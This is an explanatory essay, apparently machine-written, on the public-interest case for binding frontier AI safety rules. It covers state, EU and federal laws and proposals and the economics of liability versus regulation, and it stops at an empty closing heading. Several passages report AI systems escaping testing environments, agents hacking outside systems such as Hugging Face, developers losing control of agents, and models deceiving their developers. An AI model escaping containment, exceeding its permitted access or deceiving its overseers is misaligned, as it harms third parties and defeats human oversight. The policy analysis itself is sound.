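# Public-interest justifications for mandatory AI safety rules: public safety, democratic values and long-term human interests

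## What a public-interest justification for binding AI rules has to show

Mandatory AI safety rules legally require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models to manage the risks they create for everyone else. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such rules, the EU through its AI Act, and members of the US Congress proposed several federal versions in 2026. Supporters usually say that the rules serve the public interest. Some mean that people could die, others that a handful of companies shouldn't settle such large questions alone, and others that the future of humanity depends on how those questions are settled. These arguments need different evidence, and they don't all lead to the same law.

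### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can do many jobs, such as drafting a contract, debugging a program and answering questions about virology, unlike a system that only recommends videos. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, introduced the term and defined a frontier model as a highly capable model that could pose severe risks to public safety. That wording makes it almost true by definition that frontier models threaten the public, which a justification for binding rules has to prove.

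US legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computation instead. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), including any later fine-tuning. This measure is convenient because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article with the same main title as the white paper, warn that computing power is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for its risk.

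Training compute already gives odd results as a proxy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models were above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Yet in September Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither Google nor Anthropic had a model on Epoch's list. Either the estimates miss a lot or training compute is a poor guide to who is at the frontier, and an outsider can't easily tell which. By either measure, the group of leading developers is small. Few firms have the money, chips and staff to compete, and California reserves its fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

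### Promises and duties

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company can change or break without legal penalty. Seven companies made such commitments at the White House in July 2023. The federal framework of June 2026, under which companies may give the government access to models before release, is also voluntary. A binding rule is a legal duty on a developer, enforceable by a penalty or an order.

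Binding rules and voluntary commitments can have nearly the same content. California's law leaves each large developer to write its own safety framework, as several companies already did by choice. But the law also requires the developer to follow the framework, publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it, and make no materially false statements about its compliance. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

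Some arrangements combine voluntary and binding rules. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, but the AI Act's underlying duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, apply either way.

### The range of binding rules

Binding rules differ enormously in weight. From lightest to heaviest, the main kinds are these:

1. Publishing a safety framework: the developer must write down, make public and follow its own procedures for finding and reducing severe risks.
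2. Reporting incidents: the developer must tell a public authority about specified serious events by a deadline, which in California is 15 days, or 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
3. Independent audit: the developer must let outside examiners check its safety practices, as Illinois will require from 2028.
4. Corrective orders: the developer must fix, restrict or hold back a particular model when an authority tells it to.
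5. Approval before release: the developer must keep a model off the market until an authority agrees that it is safe enough.
6. Moratorium: developers must stop building a whole class of system, either for a set time or until some condition holds.

The Illinois audit requirement goes beyond what California and New York demand, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains. Stricter rules for frontier models in the United States are mostly proposals. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a measure to let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, which companies could challenge in federal court. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would pause the most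 advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules, require federal approval for deployment after that, and permanently ban superintelligence.

A government can use either corrective orders or prior approval to keep a model from the public. Under corrective orders, a company can release a model unless officials find a reason to stop it, while prior approval requires the company to make the case for release first. Anderljung and Korinek favor putting the burden of proof on the company for the riskiest systems, because the stakes are high and the industry knows far more about its models than any regulator does. The drawback is that a company with a harmless model also has to wait.

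### What makes an interest public

A public interest is one that people share as members of a community, whether or not they deal with the company in question, and that they can't secure individually. For example, nobody can check alone whether a model they have never used would help a stranger make a pathogen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* describes the common good, a related idea, as certain shared facilities and the common interests they serve, and explains that citizens use the idea as a shared standpoint when they argue about legislation.

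*The Public Interest*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, questions whether talk of a "collective good" can make any sense. This doubt is strong against a politician who uses the phrase without explaining it, but much weaker against someone who names the interest, such as not dying in an engineered epidemic, and the people who have it.

The public interest is different from the interest of users. A customer may want a cheap model that rarely refuses requests. But when another customer uses the same model for a cyberattack, the attack harms people who aren't customers at all.

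A majority can want something that isn't in the public interest. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 10 that even a majority can be a faction if it acts against other citizens' rights or the "permanent and aggregate interests of the community". A poll showing support for AI rules is evidence of what people want, and it may bear on who should decide, but it doesn't show that the rules protect anything.

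The interests of a nation's industry are the easiest to confuse with the public's, because politicians so often mention both together. Representative Jay Obernolte said that his FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Protection from catastrophe is a public interest on its face. Leadership may also serve the public, through wages, medicine or defense, but somebody has to make that argument. A rule that benefited only American developers would fail the test.

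### Four premises

A full justification for a binding rule has to show that:

1. a public interest is at stake;
2. existing arrangements underprotect it;
3. the rule protects it at a cost worth paying; and
4. the body imposing the rule has the authority to do so.

Aircraft certification meets all four requirements about as well as any rule does. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new airplane design before it flies. A bad design can kill passengers and people under the flight path, who can't check the design themselves. The checks cost far less than the crashes they prevent, and Congress gave the agency its power by statute.

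The case for a binding rule fails without a public interest. If a rule required an aviation agency to approve the color of airline seats, nobody could say whom it protected, since airlines and their passengers can settle that between themselves.

A justification also has to show that the rule would make people safer than existing safeguards already do. Even if the danger of plane crashes is real, mandatory certification would add only paperwork if manufacturers, insurers and courts already kept airplanes just as safe. This premise is probably the easiest to skip, because a vivid enough description of a crash feels like proof that nobody is preventing it.

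A safety rule can work and still be unjustified if it causes too much harm elsewhere. If an aviation agency required every new airplane design to fly without passengers for twenty years, it would catch some defects. But it would also keep older, less safe airplanes in service during that time and lead some people to travel by road, where more of them would die.

If a group of worried engineers, right on every technical point, padlocks an aircraft manufacturer's hangar, they may save lives, but they still have no right to bind the manufacturer. Neither the manufacturer nor the passengers can hold them to account if they are wrong next time.

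The premises depend slightly on one another. Showing that a danger is very grave can justify a more expensive rule, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to impose one. An expert who is right about a danger still needs a legislature, or a body it has empowered, to turn the advice into law.

The comparison with aviation also makes the case for AI rules look stronger than it is. Engineers broadly know what a sound wing has to do, and a wing doesn't gain new abilities after inspection. Anderljung and Korinek note that researchers had wide access to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to tell the model to think step by step. An inspector who tested GPT-3 on its first day would have approved a weaker system than the one people ended up using. A rule modeled on aircraft certification could therefore fail to achieve the same results,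 which makes the premise about protection and cost harder to establish for AI.

### Three families of reason

The reasons people give for AI rules fall into three families, and what separates them is the thing each one sets out to protect.

Public safety reasons concern death, injury and destruction affecting people alive now, many of whom have no dealings with the developer. SB 53, for example, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

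Reasons from democratic values concern the right of citizens to govern themselves, and the institutions through which they do it.

Arguments based on long-term human interests concern humanity's survival and the prospects of people not yet born. Their central idea is existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. The Sanders–Casar bill draws on these arguments when it defines superintelligence partly by the capacity to destroy or disempower humanity.

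One event can fall under more than one family. Extinction would be a public safety disaster because it would kill everyone now alive, and under the long-term argument the loss also includes everyone who would have lived later. Other events fall under only one. A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, but from which the victims recover in a year, is a safety matter. A permanent loss of human control over the future, without deaths or injuries, would fall outside SB 53's count of casualties and property damage but would be a central case for the long-term argument. That argument also stretches the word "public", since future people belong to no present electorate.

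Writers often treat two democratic arguments for binding AI rules as one. The first is that the public should decide what risks it bears. The second is that AI threatens democracy itself, for instance through mass disinformation or the concentration of power in a few hands. Anderljung and Korinek make both arguments in a single article, which lists disinformation and concentrated power among AI's potential harms and then adds that the public should have a say in decisions about AI.

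The claim that the public should decide is about rights, so it holds even if a company would decide wisely and its model has no effect on politics. If a firm releases, on its own judgment, a model that slightly raises the risk of an epidemic, elections go on as before, but nobody outside the firm had a vote on the risk. The claim that AI threatens democracy is about effects, and it needs the same kind of evidence as a safety argument. It can be true even when the public has decided, because a properly elected legislature could vote, by a fair procedure, to use AI to monitor the opposition.

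The two claims also set different requirements for a rule. Any decision by a body with proper authority can satisfy the first, including a decision to let the companies carry on. The second requires a measure that reduces the threat, which might have to restrain the government as well as the developers. Existing rules address this threat unevenly. CSIS found that the EU's Code of Practice covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, while the American state bills it compared cover only weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks, and loss of control.

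### Why a reason may support one rule and not another

Showing that some binding rule is justified doesn't show which rule to adopt. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. They support making companies disclose what they know, giving public bodies the means to check it, and using the results to design later policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, also treats mandatory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. In this argument, the speed of change is a reason to require disclosure, because governments need the information, and a reason not to write a detailed rulebook, because it would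 soon be out of date.

Each premise is harder to establish for a stricter rule. A case for prior approval has to show that published frameworks, incident reports and audits would fall short, as well as voluntary promises, because these are now available too. Stricter rules also impose greater burdens. A safety framework takes up staff time, while a moratorium deprives everyone of whatever good would have come from the models it prevented.

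But a public-interest reason sometimes supports more than the lightest rule. Disclosure helps only if someone can act on it, and Anderljung and Korinek observed in 2024 that it was unclear what the US government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a dangerous model was about to be released without adequate safeguards. Disclosure is even less useful for irreversible harms, because a report filed 15 days after the event comes too late. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backs the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, calls an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Anyone who believes that has little reason to settle for incident reports. Someone who thinks the chance is small but real may want reports and audits but still oppose a ban because of what society would lose.

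## The reasons given in laws, vetoes and company proposals

The main reasons given for American frontier AI laws are to prevent mass casualties and to make developers disclose what they know. The European Union also lists democracy among the things its AI Act protects. Concern for future generations is almost absent from the American and European texts, although campaigners for such laws warn of existential risk.

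### California's veto and the law that followed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and required them to build in a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting to protect the public. He objected to the bill's use of training cost and computing power to identify dangerous models. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security while holding back innovation that served the public good. In terms of the four premises, Newsom accepted that a public interest was at stake but doubted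 that this rule would protect it enough to justify its burdens.

A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks but does not ban the release of dangerous models. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), also requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

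The legislature gave its reasons in sixteen findings, which follow the four premises more closely than most political arguments do. Finding (j) describes the danger: advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks through AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Finding (l) is that not all developers report enough under existing arrangements to protect the public. Finding (k) addresses cost by sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature did not defend its authority to decide in any of the findings, presumably because elected legislatures seldom think they need to.

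Findings (e) to (g) have little to do with catastrophe. They present transparency as a way to protect consumers and improve accountability, competition and public trust. Transparency can serve both safety and democracy. An emergency office can use an incident report to respond to a danger, and voters can use a published framework to judge whether a company deserves its freedom. But the legislature conceded in finding (p) that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, which disclosure alone can't guarantee.

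SB 53 favors safety where it conflicts with openness. The legislature exempted incident reports from California's public records law because their contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public will see only an annual report of anonymized, combined information, starting in 2027.

The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody were hurt, the developer would have to report it only if it met another part of the definition, for example because the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

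### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature also started with a stricter bill. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the amendments of March 2026 replaced the prohibition with duties close to California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Hochul said the law set a common benchmark with California and would protect the public while the federal government lagged behind.

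Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is much like the other two states' laws but adds an audit requirement. The American Enterprise Institute describes all three states' laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In California and New York, the public safety reason stayed the same while the duty on companies became much lighter. A governor's wish to prevent mass casualties didn't indicate whether the final law would forbid dangerous releases or ask companies to describe how they avoid them.

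### Democracy in the EU AI Act

The aims in Article 1 of the EU's 2024 AI Act include a well-functioning internal market, trustworthy AI, support for innovation, and protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". SB 53's findings contain nothing similar. The article treats democracy as something AI could damage, and leaves open whether the public should decide what risks it bears.

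The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the market, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

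The Act's recitals explain its purpose but impose no duties. Recital 110 lists examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, damage to democratic processes, help with weapons, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also cites the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community, which would be an enormous disaster but one that most of humanity would survive.

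The EU AI Act makes the long-term argument only indirectly, through two references that don't require developers to do anything. Recital 27, on voluntary ethical principles, mentions monitoring AI's long-term impacts on individuals, society and democracy. Article 1 invokes the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose preamble refers to duties toward future generations.

EU lawmakers have since used the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The high-risk category is separate from systemic risk and covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Commission proposed the delay as a simplification, partly because technical standards were late. The delay gives companies more time to comply, but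 people whom an algorithm might wrongly turn down for a job or loan have to wait longer for protection.

### Federal orders and bills

President Donald Trump's order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and created no safety rule. Its stated reasons were American dominance in AI, the burden of fifty different sets of rules, and the claim that some states force ideological bias into models. None of these falls under public safety, democratic values or long-term human interests, though someone could argue that American dominance makes people safer.

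By June 2026 the White House wanted to evaluate frontier models itself, and a new order invited developers to submit them for a 30-day review. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan called this an important step and argued for a national law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials had spent the preceding months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

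Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains:

- Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year.
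- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed private verifier, with access to its unredacted records, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

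The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of SB 53's findings. None of its nine sections states a purpose, and the official title in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) refers only to federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce".

The closest thing to a reason is a definition in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model had a one in a thousand chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, an expected loss of ten lives, and doctors expected to save a hundred lives with it. Its safeguards would probably be acceptable, even if the people at risk never received care from those doctors. The definition also doesn't specify whether a developer's profits count as benefits, or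 whether the size of a catastrophe includes the people who would have lived afterward.

The bill is stricter than SB 53 about incidents, because developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. In the July announcement of the bill from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

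The bill is less flexible about which companies it covers. Officials could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If a small model turned out to be dangerous, as Newsom feared, they would need Congress to act before they could bring its developer under the rules.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger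 protections, while the FRONTIER Act would stop them from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting.

Jacobs began with an argument about who should be in charge: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." She said the companies were writing their own rules while their models hacked other companies' systems. She also mentioned threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security.

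### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals

OpenAI had made a similar argument in June in "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", a proposal for federal law. The company wrote that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules, and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. Khan (2026) examines the proposal provision by provision in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security + Technology.

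OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to conduct mandatory evaluations of the most capable models before they are released. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block the release. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

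Khan objects that an evaluation isn't really a gate if the evaluator can't refuse permission, and that the deadline weakens the rule most when CAISI is busiest. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits might be enough for most risks, but neither can undo a biological attack. Khan also sees legitimate value in OpenAI's design, which avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its release.

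The design is compatible with OpenAI's democratic argument, because Congress could choose, after a public debate, to leave the final decision on release to developers. The design is much harder to reconcile with the safety argument. If a model is dangerous enough to need a compulsory government evaluation, it is odd to let the company release it after a bad result.

OpenAI also comes closer to making the long-term argument than SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act does. It says recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, may be the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade because humans could lose the ability to understand and guide the technology. It mainly proposes that CAISI measure progress toward self-improvement. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to do that yet.

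Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later, alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a compulsory government role, but only Anthropic's proposal would let officials overrule the company.

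By October Anthropic was circulating a rather different draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that the bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The threshold is poor evidence of weakness, since SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use almost the same one. The Commerce Department's sole power matters more, because a dangerous release could go ahead if the department was slow or unwilling to act.

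### How the texts compare

The table shows how the main laws, orders and proposals use the three kinds of reason. For the bills, it includes reasons that sponsors gave in public.

| Text | Public safety | Democratic values | Long-term human interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Main reason: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Accountability and public trust, through disclosure | None |
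| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Main reason: severe harm from frontier models | Outside scrutiny of developers | No duty depends on them |
| EU AI Act | Health, safety and public security | Democracy and the rule of law, in Article 1 | Indirect, through a recital and the Charter |
| Federal order, December 2025 | Secondary to national leadership | Opposes what it calls ideological bias in models | None |
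| Federal order, June 2026 | Security, through voluntary review | None prominent | None prominent |
| FRONTIER Act | Main reason: catastrophic risk | Accountability of the largest developers | None, unless "catastrophic risk" includes lost future lives |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Public safety and national security | Companies shouldn't police themselves | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Severe risks, including weapons and cyberattacks | Representative government should set the rules | Human ability to guide advanced AI |

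The American texts rest mainly on public safety and transparency. They also contain democratic arguments, which are easy to miss because the texts rarely use the word "democracy". Jacobs's objection to companies policing themselves is a democratic argument, and the emphasis on accountability in SB 53 is partly democratic too. Both concern control over developers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do little to restrain the government, because both exclude lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. If a federal agency lawfully used a model to monitor the president's critics, that would not be a catastrophic risk under either text.

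Some American bills have wider aims. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing program. Its opening section (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025) lists risks to civil liberties and labor markets as well as public safety, and anticipates AI with human-level abilities in almost every field. MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the resulting plan for federal oversight could include evaluations for existential risk. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, the act makes the long-term argument in terms of existential risk and does not appeal separately to the interests of future generations.

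### Stated purposes and actual motives

A stated purpose can affect how a law works. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, so a judge interpreting an unclear duty could consult the law's findings on catastrophic risk.

A law's wording is limited evidence of why legislators voted for it, because some of it reflects what a legislature has the power to do. EU lawmakers put the internal market first in Article 1 because they relied mainly on a treaty power to harmonize that market. The FRONTIER Act repeatedly mentions "interstate or foreign commerce" because the US Constitution allows Congress to regulate it. California's constitution requires findings for any limit on public access, so the state's legislature explained why it was keeping incident reports secret. Lawmakers would probably have written much the same words whatever their motives.

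Legislators can also support the same bill for different reasons. Obernolte promised protection from catastrophe, clear rules for developers and American leadership, which gave colleagues who cared about only one of these a reason to vote yes.

The timing of a law may be better evidence of why politicians supported it than its stated purpose. The White House changed its position after the Mythos announcement, and both Houchin and Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments. This suggests that recent events influenced politicians more than any general theory of risk did, although a politician who already wanted a law would also have reason to cite those events.

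It is unclear why legislators leave out future generations. They may not think about them, may expect the argument to lose votes, or may see no need to make it because a rule that prevents human extinction also protects future people. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity", and asked for binding standards and independent audits. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and Consumer Reports both signed the letter. If the Senate grants their request, the law may look the same regardless of which group persuaded it.

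Legislators' motives don't settle whether a law is justified. A legislator could vote for mandatory audits to please a donor who owns an auditing firm, and the audits might still prevent an epidemic. Sincere fear for humanity could also lead legislators to pass a rule that no agency has the staff to enforce.

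## Public safety: harm to third parties and the limits of liability

The public-safety argument starts with who gets hurt. If a criminal uses a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even though they never bought the model or agreed to its terms of service. The developer may lose some customers and a lawsuit, but much less than the patients lose. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

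1. A frontier model can injure people who neither bought nor used it.
2. Its developer bears only part of that loss.
3. A company that bears only part of a loss takes less care than the loss warrants.
4. So developers will take too little care unless something besides the market makes them take more.

The fourth step does not by itself justify regulation, because lawsuits, insurance or taxes might supply the missing pressure. Anyone who wants a binding rule also has to show that these are not enough.

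The first step is the easiest to support. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), part of a suit by four nonprofits against five frontier developers, alleges that AI agents recently tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. No court has ruled on these claims, and the alleged damage was modest, but the targets didn't have to be customers of an AI company to be attacked.

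### Three causes of market failure

A market failure occurs when people trading freely for their own benefit leave society worse off than it could have been. Market failure in frontier AI has at least three possible causes, which have different remedies.

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so those who cause it have too little reason to avoid it. When a company sells a hacking tool, it and the customer both gain, while a hospital hacked with it pays for the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows why customers don't correct this. In the paper's model, people who expect an AI product to harm them will pay less for it, which gives the developer a reason to care. Their fear of harm from other people's use doesn't affect the price, because they can't protect themselves by refusing to buy.

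Hidden information is a separate problem because buyers who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one won't pay extra for care, so the careful developer can't recover its cost. Outsiders seem to know much less than developers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

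Safety can also be a public good, meaning that one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. If a developer publishes a method for stopping models from helping to design pathogens, everyone is safer, including rivals that paid nothing for the research. Each company would therefore prefer that another one pay. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information with each other, so they need a government or private body as a go-between.

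Disclosure helps with hidden information but doesn't remove externalities, because a fully informed customer might still choose a cheap, powerful model that endangers strangers. Governments can fund safety research as a public good, but the research won't make a company hold back a profitable model. Externalities matter most to the public-safety argument because they explain why even a well-informed company might release a model that does society more harm than good.

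### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a firm $2 billion but add a 0.5 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage to outsiders. The expected damage is 0.5 percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. That is $3 billion more than the early release would earn, so society should want the firm to wait.

But if the firm can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is 0.5 percent of that, or $0.5 billion. It expects to come out $1.5 billion ahead, so it releases the model. Lawyers and economists call such a firm "judgment-proof" because victims who win in court can't collect more than it has.

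The same gap discourages cheaper precautions. A $300 million safety program that halved the risk would save society an expected $2.5 billion but save the firm only $250 million. A firm that looked only at its own losses wouldn't pay for the program.

More generally, the firm releases the model when

*B* > *p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*),

where *B* is its gain, *p* the probability of disaster, *q* the chance that victims successfully sue, *H* the harm and *A* the most the firm can pay. Society would want the release only if *B* > *p* × *H*. With these numbers and a certain lawsuit, the firm would wait only if it could pay at least $400 billion. Even a firm with unlimited money would release the model if victims had less than a 40 percent chance of winning.

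The example depends on several assumptions:

- The firm cares only about its expected profit. Real executives may also care about strangers, or fear disgrace and prison.
- Everyone knows that the risk is 0.5 percent. Nobody can measure the risk from a real frontier model that precisely.
- Waiting removes the added risk. It would remove less if a competitor released a similar model anyway.
- The firm's $2 billion is the whole benefit of early release. Customers often value a product at more than its price, and outsiders can gain too, for example if the model finds flaws in hospital software before criminals do.

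The last assumption is the most doubtful. If early release brought customers and outsiders another $4 billion in benefits, society would gain a net $1 billion and the firm would be right to go ahead. A developer that ignores harm to strangers may also ignore benefits to them, so externalities can make it too slow as well as too reckless.

The bankruptcy argument is also weaker for smaller disasters. The firm in the example could pay for $1 billion in damage, the threshold at which SB 53 treats property damage as catastrophic, and several frontier developers probably could too. A law with a threshold this low needs further justification, such as the difficulty of tracing harm to a developer or the fact that money can't bring back the dead.

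### When regulation is better than liability

Liability makes a company pay after it causes harm, while safety regulation sets rules it must follow beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

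Differences in knowledge mostly favor liability over regulation for frontier AI, because developers build and test the models and so should be better than officials at finding cheap ways to make them safer. A regulator with less information may demand useless precautions or miss important ones. Shavell (2011) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that under liability the state doesn't have to estimate the expected harm, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs.

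But developers don't always know what their own models are doing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. Governments may also know things that companies don't, such as which terrorist groups are trying to make a biological weapon.

Inability to pay favors regulation, but mainly for the largest disasters, for the reason the worked example gives.

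The chance that a company will escape a lawsuit favors regulation even for much smaller harms. If a terrorist learned from three models and a textbook, investigators might never establish which one enabled the attack. A fraud that costs a million people $20 each may give none of them enough reason to sue. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the intrusion, let alone identified the company behind it.

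Administrative costs are harder to judge. Courts need to act only when someone sues, whereas a regulator has to pay its staff even in a year without accidents. But only a few companies build frontier models, and Ball, who opposes a centralized regulator, argues that this makes frontier development fairly easy for the law to keep track of without a huge increase in government capacity. Checking a dozen safety frameworks would be cheap by government standards, but testing every new model properly would take scarce experts and expensive computers.

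Shavell concluded that societies are broadly right to leave typical accidents to the courts and to regulate activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm. Bad medical advice from a chatbot to one person resembles a typical accident, while a model that helps start an epidemic is closer to a chemical plant that could poison a city.

Governments can combine liability with regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack perfect information and companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. A regulator can set a minimum safety standard for every developer, and the threat of lawsuits gives a developer with an unusually dangerous model a reason to do more.

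### When developers are too optimistic

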